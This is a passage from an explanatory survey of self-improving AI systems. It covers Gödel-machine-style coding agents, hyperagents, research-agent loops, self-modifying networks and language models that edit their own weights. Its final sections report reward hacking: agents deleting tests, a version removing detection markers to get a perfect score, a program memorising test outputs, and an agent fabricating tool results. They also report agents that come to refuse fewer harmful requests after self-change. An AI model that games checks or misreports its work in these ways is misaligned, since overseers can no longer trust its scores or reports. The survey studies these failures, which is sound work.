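| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead on SWE-bench is only two tasks, which could be luck. The saving in processor time is much larger, partly because the machine creates and tests versions in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the improved agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the original. The human-designed SWE-agent scored 39.6% with the same model.

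The clade estimate also predicted the best descendant's score better than a version's own score did, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left the branch containing that descendant out of the estimate. These correlations give more weight to versions with more tests. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's lead on SWE-bench is much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent's measure.

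Descendants inherit their ancestor's tools, so a version with a good file-search tool will tend to have high-scoring descendants even if it edits code badly. The clade estimate therefore combines what a version passes on with how well it edits. It helps the search choose which versions to build on, but a higher estimate doesn't prove that an agent has become better at improving itself.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a program that knew every clade's true value could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs take no time. The last assumption removes the Gödel machine's main practical difficulty. Their system also has to estimate a clade's value by averaging past results, while the true value depends on versions that don't exist yet.

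### Letting the meta agent change

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the step that writes its edit instructions, but a hyperagent can change its own. The experiments began with a very simple hyperagent. Its task agent sent each task to a language model once and returned the response. Its meta agent could run commands and edit files, and it received the location of the code and earlier results and the number of iterations left. It could change anything in the program, including itself. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an archive kept the earlier versions.

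Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported the median. On Polyglot, 80 iterations raised the hyperagents' score on the full benchmark from 0.084 to 0.267. This gain is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although the hyperagents had no hand-written instructions for improving a coding agent.

In another experiment, each run lasted 100 iterations and covered two kinds of task. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised by writing reward functions for walking forwards. The test was to write one for getting the robot's torso as high as possible, which the robot does better by jumping than by standing tall.

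| Method | Paper review (95% interval) | Robot reward design (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, designed for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
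| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The full hyperagents did significantly better than the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive. But five runs can't give very strong evidence, since even five wins out of five would happen by luck about 3% of the time.

The hyperagents' strongest competitor was a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions people had rewritten for these two tasks. The hyperagents had higher median scores on both, but neither difference was statistically significant. They nearly always found reward functions that made the robot jump, while the customised machine often found ones that only made it stand tall. These results suggest that the hyperagents did about as well as the customised machine without people adapting them to the tasks.

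The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent improved at reviewing. The starting program did nothing to put the model's answer into the required format, so it scored zero whatever the answer was. Zhang and colleagues point out that this was an interface failure and that part of the early improvement came from learning the format.

That part may be large. One hyperagent's saved notes list its accuracy on accepted and rejected papers separately, and the figures imply that about half of its practice papers had been accepted. If the same is true of the test papers, random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. The format problem also makes the comparison with a fixed meta agent harder to interpret. The fixed meta agent's median of 0.0 means that at least three of its five runs scored 0, probably because their agents never learned the format. The robot task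 is more informative, because the fixed meta agent made progress on it and still finished well behind the hyperagents, at 0.213 against 0.372.

### Improvement@k

Zhang and colleagues also measured the meta agent's ability directly. A meta agent starts with a given task agent and may produce up to k new ones, building on its earlier attempts if it likes. The researchers choose the best of these on validation tasks and score it on separate test tasks. Then

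improvement@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of the starting agent

If the starting agent scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new ones scores 0.45, improvement@50 is 0.25. The meta agent stays fixed throughout, so improvement@50 measures how good it already is at improving agents.

The test of whether this ability carries over to new work used one hyperagent from each of the five runs on papers and robots, chosen because its descendants had improved quickly. The new task was to match human experts' grades for solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The task agent and the meta agent were also transferred separately.

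| Parts transferred from earlier runs | Improvement@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The transferred meta agent had never worked on mathematics grading, so this is the most direct evidence so far that a language-model agent can become better at producing improvements. Agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine had an improvement@50 of 0.0 on the same task. Their earlier progress seems to have depended on the instructions people had written for them.

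The hyperagents had learned to keep records. One wrote code that compares the average of its last five scores with the average of the previous five. The saved notes also contain diagnoses and plans. According to one set of notes, version 55 rejected too many papers and version 64 was better balanced. An edit then overcorrected, and version 66 accepted 94% of the papers. The next edit added explicit grounds for rejection. A meta agent that keeps such notes can avoid repeating a mistake, whatever the task.

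But the starting agent for mathematics grading also scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format. The same problem had come up in paper review, so a meta agent that had learned to look for it could raise the score a lot in one step. Checking the output format is a real skill in an improver, but a much narrower one than readers might infer from an improvement of 0.62.

A further experiment avoids this problem by starting from ProofAutoGrader, an existing proof grader. This grader already worked, and improving it was evidently much harder than repairing one that didn't. After 200 iterations with a transferred meta agent, the test score was 0.700, compared with 0.670 for the original grader. On the full benchmark, which includes problems used during development, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, while the average size of the grading errors hardly changed.

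### Improving a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent that does AI research receives code with a measurable score, such as a program that trains a model, and edits it until it has spent a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code.

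The research agent can see one set of scores while it works. When it has finished, the system grades its solutions on data the agent never sees, and keeps the rewrite only if this hidden grade is higher than the best so far. An agent therefore gains nothing by merely fitting its solutions to the visible scores. Every version gets the same budget, so none can get a higher grade by spending more.

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the hidden grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites. The best of many noisy grades is partly luck. Also, one change in the final agent repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed, and this repair may have raised the agent's grade without making it a better researcher. But the gains also appeared on four outside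 benchmarks, where the final agent did at least as well as the human-built one.

The starting agent always refined its best solution so far, while the final agent divided its effort among several strategies. The final agent also gave the language model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. It was less prone to reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. On a set of programs for graphics processors, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although the search had never selected for a lower rate.

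In that run, however, the outer loop always used the same human-built research agent, which had a stronger language model than the agent it was rewriting. The run therefore leaves open whether the agent it produced would be a better improver.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this with what they call the ignition test, in which they put the version from step 47 into the outer loop. This version and the human-built agent each had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same research agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but the results varied too much between runs for Srikanth and colleagues to say which is better, and more runs would have cost too much.

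### Do the gains compound?

Gains compound if a better improver produces a still better one. The transfer to mathematics grading supports the first step, in which self-modification produces a better improver, but the evidence for further steps is weak. The transferred meta agents had a large advantage when no meta agent could change. That advantage almost disappeared when Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents keep modifying themselves on mathematics grading for 200 iterations. Those with a transferred start reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

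This may be because the new hyperagents learned the same skills for themselves, or because there was little room left for improvement. Either way, an early lead in the ability to improve did not grow. Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reaches the same conclusion about the field as a whole.

The main limit may be the language model, which stayed the same throughout these experiments, because the meta agent relies on it for reasoning however good the surrounding code becomes. Models differ greatly in how well they design agents. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), only 5 of 39 combinations of model, scaffold and task produced agents that beat the average of the human-made agents, and four of those five used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet or Opus.

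### AI that helps to build its successors

AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

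Unlike an agent that edits itself, a laboratory relies on people to choose the research directions and on many copies of a model to write code and run experiments, and it produces a newly trained model with different weights. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). No one can rerun a year of a laboratory's research with the improver frozen, so METR has to infer AI's contribution from benchmark scores, interviews and internal records. Researchers can freeze the improver in experiments with hyperagents, but so far only with a language model whose weights never change.

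## Can a neural network change its own learning rule or weights?

Researchers built systems that changed their own learning rules long before language models could write code. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a system that keeps a self-modification only while the reward rate since that change is higher than the rate since every earlier change still in place. Otherwise, the system undoes the change.

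### The success-story algorithm

The learner runs only once, and its clock never resets. Learning is an action like any other, so time spent on it lowers the reward per step. Before each self-modification, the learner saves the old values on a stack so that it can restore them later. At every evaluation, it also saves a checkpoint with the current time and the total reward so far.

Let R(t) be the total reward up to step t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the surviving checkpoints, oldest first. After each evaluation, the following must hold:

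R(t) / t < (R(t) − R(t₁)) / (t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂)) / (t − t₂) < …

Each term is the reward per step since some moment in the learner's run, and the first term counts from the start. Suppose a learner evaluated itself at steps 200, 500 and 800, and changed itself just after each evaluation. At step 1,000, its total reward is 200.

| Counting from | Total reward at that point | Reward since | Steps since | Reward per step |
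|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.200 |
| Step 200 | 20 | 180 | 800 | 0.225 |
| Step 500 | 65 | 135 | 500 | 0.270 |
| Step 800 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 0.250 |

The algorithm begins with the latest checkpoint. Since 0.250 is less than 0.270, it undoes everything the learner changed after step 800 and deletes that checkpoint. It then compares 0.270 with 0.225. Since 0.270 is higher, it keeps the changes made between steps 500 and 800 and stops. It undoes the changes made after step 800 even though the average reward since then, 0.250, was above the lifetime average of 0.200.

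The algorithm credits each change with all later reward, including reward that comes from later changes. An edit that earns nothing by itself, like the one that improved an agent's logs, can therefore survive if it leads to a useful repair before the next evaluation. But the algorithm evaluates each change on a single stretch of experience and puts no limit on the probability of error. Useless changes survive if the tasks happen to get easier, and no change can survive if reward keeps falling whatever the learner does.

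In one experiment, the learner picked its instructions at random from a table of probabilities. One instruction raised a probability in that table by 15%, so the learner could make any instruction more likely, including that one. The learner had to compute five functions of increasing difficulty, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million trials, it computed the hardest one almost perfectly. It had modified itself about 500,000 times, and about 200 of those changes were still in place. It modified itself much more often soon after the start than near the end, when it had little left to learn.

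Random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials for the hardest function, but that comparison favours the learner because it could practise on easier functions first. A maze experiment better shows the benefit of undoing changes. An agent had to find up to seven goals and adjusted its search after each success. Without the success-story algorithm, it took about 1.8 million steps in total and ended with 996 changes in place, compared with about 0.9 million steps and 63 changes with the algorithm.

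The design also lets a learner decide how many rewards must arrive before its next evaluation. This gives slow changes time to show a benefit, but it could keep a bad change in place for a while. In the experiment with functions, Schmidhuber and colleagues fixed the delay at five rewards.

### A matrix that rewrites itself

A neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, a table of numbers that normally stays the same after training. In 1993 Schmidhuber proposed a network that could read and change any of its own weights by giving the weight's address. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, designed a version that changes a whole pattern of weights at once. For every input x, the matrix W produces four things:

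y, k, q, β = W φ(x)

It then updates itself:

new W = W + σ(β) × (W φ(q) − W φ(k)) ⊗ φ(k)

The terms have the following roles:

- y is the output, such as a guess at what an image shows.
- k, the key, selects the part of the matrix to change.
- q, the query, selects the part of the matrix that supplies the new values.
- β sets the learning rate, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.
- φ turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.
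- ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in another, which gives a table the same size as W.

Suppose φ(k) is 1 at position 3 and 0 elsewhere, and φ(q) is 1 at position 7 and 0 elsewhere. Then W φ(k) is column 3 of the matrix W, and W φ(q) is column 7. If σ(β) is 0.5, the update moves column 3 halfway towards column 7 and leaves the other columns unchanged. In practice, the key and the query each mix many columns.

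The same matrix, W, produces the output, the key, the query and the learning rate, so each update can also affect how the next one works. In the full version, W produces four learning rates, one each for the parts of W that produce the output, the key, the query and the learning rates themselves. Ordinary gradient descent sets only the starting values of W. W then changes with every input, and there is no acceptance rule for these changes.

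Irie and colleagues compared it with DeltaNet, in which a fixed set of weights writes a second, changing set. In the image tests, a network receives a few labelled examples of five kinds of object and then classifies new images.

| Test | Self-referential matrix | DeltaNet | Same network without self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, one example of each kind | 47.0% | 47.0% | – |
| Photographs, five examples of each kind | 61.4% | 62.7% | – |
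| Photographs, after a sudden switch from handwritten characters | 53.3% | 50.4% | – |
| Six video games, score on new levels | 20.0 | 18.6 | 15.3 |

Most of the benefit in the games seems to come from changing some weights during play, which DeltaNet can also do. Letting the matrix change the weights that direct those changes adds little. The game scores have a standard deviation of almost 2 points, so the matrix's lead over DeltaNet in the games could be due to chance. Its lead after a switch of task is more interesting, because a network that can adjust how it adapts should do better when the task changes.

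The changes need time to build up. When Irie and colleagues erased them every 50 steps, the game score fell to 16.1, about the same as without self-modification. They also warn that nothing guarantees a matrix will still serve its original training objective after changing itself for a long time.

### Optimisers that train themselves

A learned optimiser is a small neural network that replaces the usual formula for updating weights. It takes in the slope of the error for each weight and outputs how far to move that weight. A hand-designed optimiser normally trains this network. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) instead started with a population of untrained learned optimisers and used them to train themselves. A selection procedure favoured the ones that worked better.

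Progress was slow at first, because a random optimiser is bad at training anything, including optimisers. It sped up as the optimisers improved. Earlier gains did help produce later ones, although a system that starts from random numbers has many easy improvements available.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber wanted to avoid a separate procedure for optimising how a network changes itself. In their method, fitness monotonic execution, networks modify themselves as they run, and the system gives more running time to versions that have earned more reward. A version that makes bad changes therefore gets few chances to make more. With this rule alone, networks got better at modifying themselves and learned to solve simple control problems and bandit problems, where a player has to find out which of several slot machines pays best.

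### A model that writes its own lessons

Ren and colleagues point out that early self-improving systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights, while a language model can describe a promising change in words. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method that uses this ability. The model writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes instructions such as the step size or the number of training steps.

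The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes SEAL as two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes on it, called self-edits, such as facts that follow from the text. Ordinary training on these notes changes the model's weights slightly, and the updated model answers questions without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, the model writes several self-edits, the system keeps those that led to better answers, and the model trains on them to write more like them in future.

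Zweiger and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights.

| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model | 46.3% |
| Its own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is the most relevant to self-improvement. Gradient descent turned the notes into new weights in both cases, so the gain came from the model learning to write better notes.

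As the model in SEAL learned one passage after another, it also started to forget the earlier ones, and its scores on them gradually fell. The outer loop rewards a self-edit for helping with the current passage, so one that damages older knowledge can still earn the full reward.

### A model that edits its own weights

SEAL uses gradient descent to choose new weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model choose them itself. They used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, along with a Python program for reading and replacing its own weights. It could run itself up to 20 times, for example to answer the same problems with and without an edit. The software blocked any code that calculated gradients or ran an optimiser.

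The model's main weakness was that it often failed to stop. About a third of its answers reached the length limit of 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text). In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times.

In the main series of eight sessions, the software tested each finished edit on 256 reserved practice problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. Fan and colleagues tested the submitted edits on 490 other problems, using eight answers per problem. The unedited model scored 57.2%.

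| Session | Edit | Decision | Score on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise one setting by 3.0 in seven layers | Submit | 57.8% |
| 2 | Subtract a pattern linked to unfinished answers from the last layer's output | Submit | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None that passed the model's own tests | Withdraw | – |
| 5 and 6 | Change how fast some layers forget | Withdraw after the check | – |
| 8 | Raise the same setting as in session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | Submit | 63.8% |

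The gain in session 1 could be chance. The 6.6-point gain in session 8 is the best of three, but its 95% interval runs from 5.0 to 8.1, so chance can't explain it.

The 48 layers keep a running summary of the text so far. According to the model's own explanation, the edit makes the layers forget older text faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. That drop is about as large as the gain in accuracy, so the edit probably helped the model deliver answers it could already find and did not teach it any mathematics.

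Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session began from the original weights, and the software replaced the previous edit with each new one without checking which was better. If the three edits had come in a random order, there would have been a one in six chance of their running from worst to best.

### Smaller models and a damaged copy

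Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model wrote code that mostly didn't work, and made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights. It kept adding edits even though the edited versions solved none of its test problems, and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests couldn't detect any damage. The edit it submitted cut its score from 47.5% to zero.

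Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. Their evidence is thin, since they report only one full session of this kind for each smaller model. Under the same length limit, the largest model didn't improve itself either. It found an edit that helped on ten problems, but withdrew it after a broader set of 30 showed no clear benefit. Its successful edits came from sessions with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, which left time for more tests. The clearest difference between the models is that the largest one acted on its test results.

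In another experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the largest model, and the copy then solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It found a matrix whose largest weight was 1,397 times the typical one, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. This raised the copy's score to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have raised it to 55.0%, so the model had found the right matrix, but its changes to the others lowered the score. The repair also raised the copy's score across six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original, although the model had not used images to find the repair.

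### When one model edits another

Earlier in November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had published a much larger gain from direct editing, but they used a strong model to edit a weak one. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights in a Qwen3.5 model, or about 0.016%. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

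This model had the same problem with repetition as its larger relative, but far worse. Astra traced the repetition to two layers and weakened the signal that caused it, which cut the share of test answers that ran out of space from 93% to 33.1%. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets into loops, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues concluded that such edits can remove an obstacle to abilities a model already has, but may not be able to create new ones.

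Astra's own weights stayed the same, so the experiment improved the edited models but not Astra's ability to edit. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* adds that the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who did not take part in the work, thinks Astra was probably able to edit them only because its training included earlier experiments in which people had done the same.

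### Changing a network while it learns

An edit to a finished network has to work with whatever the network has already learned. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes agents that intervene earlier, while the network is still training. An agent reads the network's internal state, looks for something the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the training objective, the update rule or the network's structure. It can also write a short program and insert it as a new layer. Gradient descent then trains the rest of the network around the program and adjusts how much the network relies on it.

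In one experiment on a benchmark of classical algorithms, an ordinary network solved problems of the sizes it had trained on but often failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Layers that the agent added during training raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. This makes sense because a program applies the same rule to every size, while gradient descent may find a shortcut that works only on the training examples.

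doubleAI also let the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash act as the agent on itself. With an added layer that reads the model's own internal state, its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%. Such competitions have only about 30 problems each, so the gain may amount to four or five problems.

### Do the gains add up over rounds?

None of these systems can change everything about how it learns, and only some of them build one change on another.

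| System | What stays fixed | Do later changes build on earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Success-story algorithm | The test for undoing changes, and the basic instructions | Yes, on small tasks |
| Self-referential matrix | The form of the update equation | Yes, until the end of an episode or image sequence, when the matrix returns to its starting values |
| Self-trained optimisers | The optimisers' design and the selection procedure | Yes, and progress speeds up at first |
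| Fitness monotonic execution | The rule for sharing out running time | Yes, on small tasks |
| SEAL | Gradient descent, and the questions that decide the reward | Partly, since new lessons weaken old ones |
| Qwen3.5 editing itself | The editor's weights during a session, the input and output layers, and the final check | No, every session starts from the original weights |
| Agents that act during training | The agent's own weights, when it works on another network | Yes for the network, within one training run |

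Fan and colleagues suggest letting the edited model run the next session on itself, and they want a person to approve each new model before anyone uses it. They have not yet tested whether the edited model finds better edits than the original.

Another round may help less. The edits from sessions 2 and 8 both work mainly by reducing the number of unfinished answers, so their gains probably overlap, and applying both may yield less than the sum of 4.0 and 6.6 points. Stopping the model from repeating itself also may not make it better at choosing what to change next, unless its reasoning during the editing sessions was getting stuck in the same way.

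## What goes wrong when self-changes are selected by a score?

An edit can raise an agent's score by making the agent better at its tasks or by making the score easier to earn, and a rule that selects edits by score alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose a coding agent repairs 60 of 100 programs, and a repair counts as successful if none of the project's tests fail. One edit gives the agent a better file-search tool and raises its score to 63. Another makes it delete any test that its code fails, which raises its score to 100. The rule selects the second edit, an example of reward hacking, even though the agent's repairs are no better than before.

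An ordinary agent that deletes tests during one task may do the next task honestly, but once a self-modifying agent makes the deletion part of its own code, every successor inherits it. The score can then no longer be used to reject bad edits, because an agent whose real repairs fall from 60 to 40 after a later edit still scores 100. Fresh test tasks don't help, because the agent deletes the failing tests in those too.

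An early example comes from EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. It searched for heuristics (rules of thumb), including heuristics for finding more heuristics. Lenat tested it by having it design fleets for a space-combat game. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, each concept in the program had a slot called Worth, whose value rose or fell with experience, up to a maximum of 1,000. Another slot, My Creator, at first held Lenat's name in every concept. As the program ran, more and more of these slots held the name of the heuristic that had produced the concept.

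EURISKO judged heuristics partly by their recorded discoveries, and any heuristic could edit the record. One heuristic that had discovered nothing wrote its own name into the creator slot of other useful heuristics. According to Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, this would cause EURISKO to use it more often. Lenat usually left EURISKO running overnight and checked it in the morning, when he sometimes removed errors and unpromising heuristics by hand.

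### A perfect score for removing the detector

The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar in an experiment on one of its own faults. When its prompt became very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. One log contained a report that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although the model had not run any. According to Sakana AI, the log becomes part of the model's next input, so the agent went on as if its code had passed the tests.

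Zhang and colleagues then asked the machine to evolve versions that didn't fabricate tool use. Each version worked on three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 2 points per task. It earned one point if its log contained no fabricated tool use, and a second if it had also used tools in every call to the model.

To detect the fault, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated a tool call would tend to copy the markers too, so the checker looked for them in the model's own text. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers. They also hid the checker's code from the agent, because they had seen more cheating when the agent could read it.

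The run lasted 150 iterations. Version 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had first improved the logging to make invented tool use easier to spot, then tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the model's output so that they couldn't mislead the agent later. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second replaced the markers with a different format for recording tool use. The model now had no markers to copy, so the checker found none, whether or not the model was still inventing results.

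A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which a programmer might make just to tidy up. The experiment doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the checker. Intent doesn't affect selection, because an edit that disables a checker by accident earns the same score as one that does so on purpose.

The archive records every change, so Zhang and colleagues found the problem by reading the edit that produced version 114 and seeing that the markers were gone. Going by the score alone, they would have preferred version 114 to version 96.

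### Comparing visible and hidden scores

To measure how often this happens, researchers need a second score that the agent never sees. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study that Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint in *SpecBench*, compared the visible and hidden scores in two settings. Despite the title, the agents improved programs for set tasks, not their own code, but they used the same loop of proposing a change, testing it and building on what scores well.

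In one setting, the agents had to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was how fast a whole neural network trained with the new kernel installed. In the other setting, the agents wrote programs for ten optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing. The visible score came from a limited set of test cases and the hidden score from the full set. In both settings, Zhao and colleagues counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score did not.

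They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, with 100 steps per run and three runs per task. Each model worked in five set-ups, one of which had no safeguard. In the other four, the model reviewed its own work for signs of reward hacking, and any warning went into its later prompts. Three of these set-ups ran the review at random after a step, with a probability of 10%, 15% or 20%. The fourth ran it whenever the visible score reached a new best.

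Across all set-ups, 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the results on optimisation problems were reward hacking. Without reviews, the rates on kernels ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but on the optimisation problems GPT-5.1-Codex had the higher rate, at 55.7% compared with 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Longer searches made the problem worse. On the kernels, the share of tasks with a visible improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100. Zhao and colleagues think the early steps find most of the real improvements, and later steps increasingly find ways to exploit the score.

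The reviews had mixed results.

| When the model reviewed its work | Reward hacking, kernels | Reward hacking, optimisation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the set-ups cut reward hacking on kernels by 17 to 19 points. It's hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't, so a designer couldn't rely on this result. Reviewing each new best score worked best on the kernels and worst on the optimisation problems.

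The rates also include results that most people wouldn't call cheating. If an operation takes 1% of training time, a kernel that really runs twice as fast speeds up training by only about half a percent, which a measurement can easily miss. On the optimisation problems, a program counts as reward hacking if it merely overfits the visible test cases. These are still false gains, and an acceptance rule that uses only the visible score will keep them along with the tricks.

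In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues had agents write 30 larger programs, ranging from a simple file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Their most extreme case was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. At one point the search had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But it selected a 2,900-line program that stored the right outputs for the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

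Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, features worked individually but failed in combination. For example, a database could join two tables and group rows, but couldn't group the rows of a joined table. Every model had a gap between its visible and hidden scores, though stronger models had smaller gaps.

Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the gap for one database from 35 points to 9 but widened the gap for the compiler by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help when the agent could already do the work and only lacked the signal.

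### Safety lost as a side effect

An agent can become less safe even if it never games the score, because the score may not measure safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They studied agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow to do better at ordinary tasks, then tested how the agents behaved when a request or situation was dangerous.

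A coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and saved the strategies it learned, with no change to its weights. With those strategies in its prompt, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another experiment, an automatic search spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for short programming problems. The best workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers independently and then chose among them. On requests for malicious code, the choosing step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

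An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory about what people want. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past cases with user ratings and gave them to agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one example, the records linked reassurance with good ratings, and the medical agent advised a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. None of the models acted unsafely in the test cases without these memories, but with them the models did so 71.8% of the time on average. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, this figure measures how strongly such records can mislead an agent, not how often an agent would collect them by itself.

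Shao and colleagues also tried adding a reminder to the prompt. For memory, they told the agent to treat past cases as references and decide for itself. For the workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety in the choosing step.

| What changed | What the test measured | Before | After | After, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
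| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Records of past users' ratings | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The reminders helped each time, but none of them restored the original level of safety.

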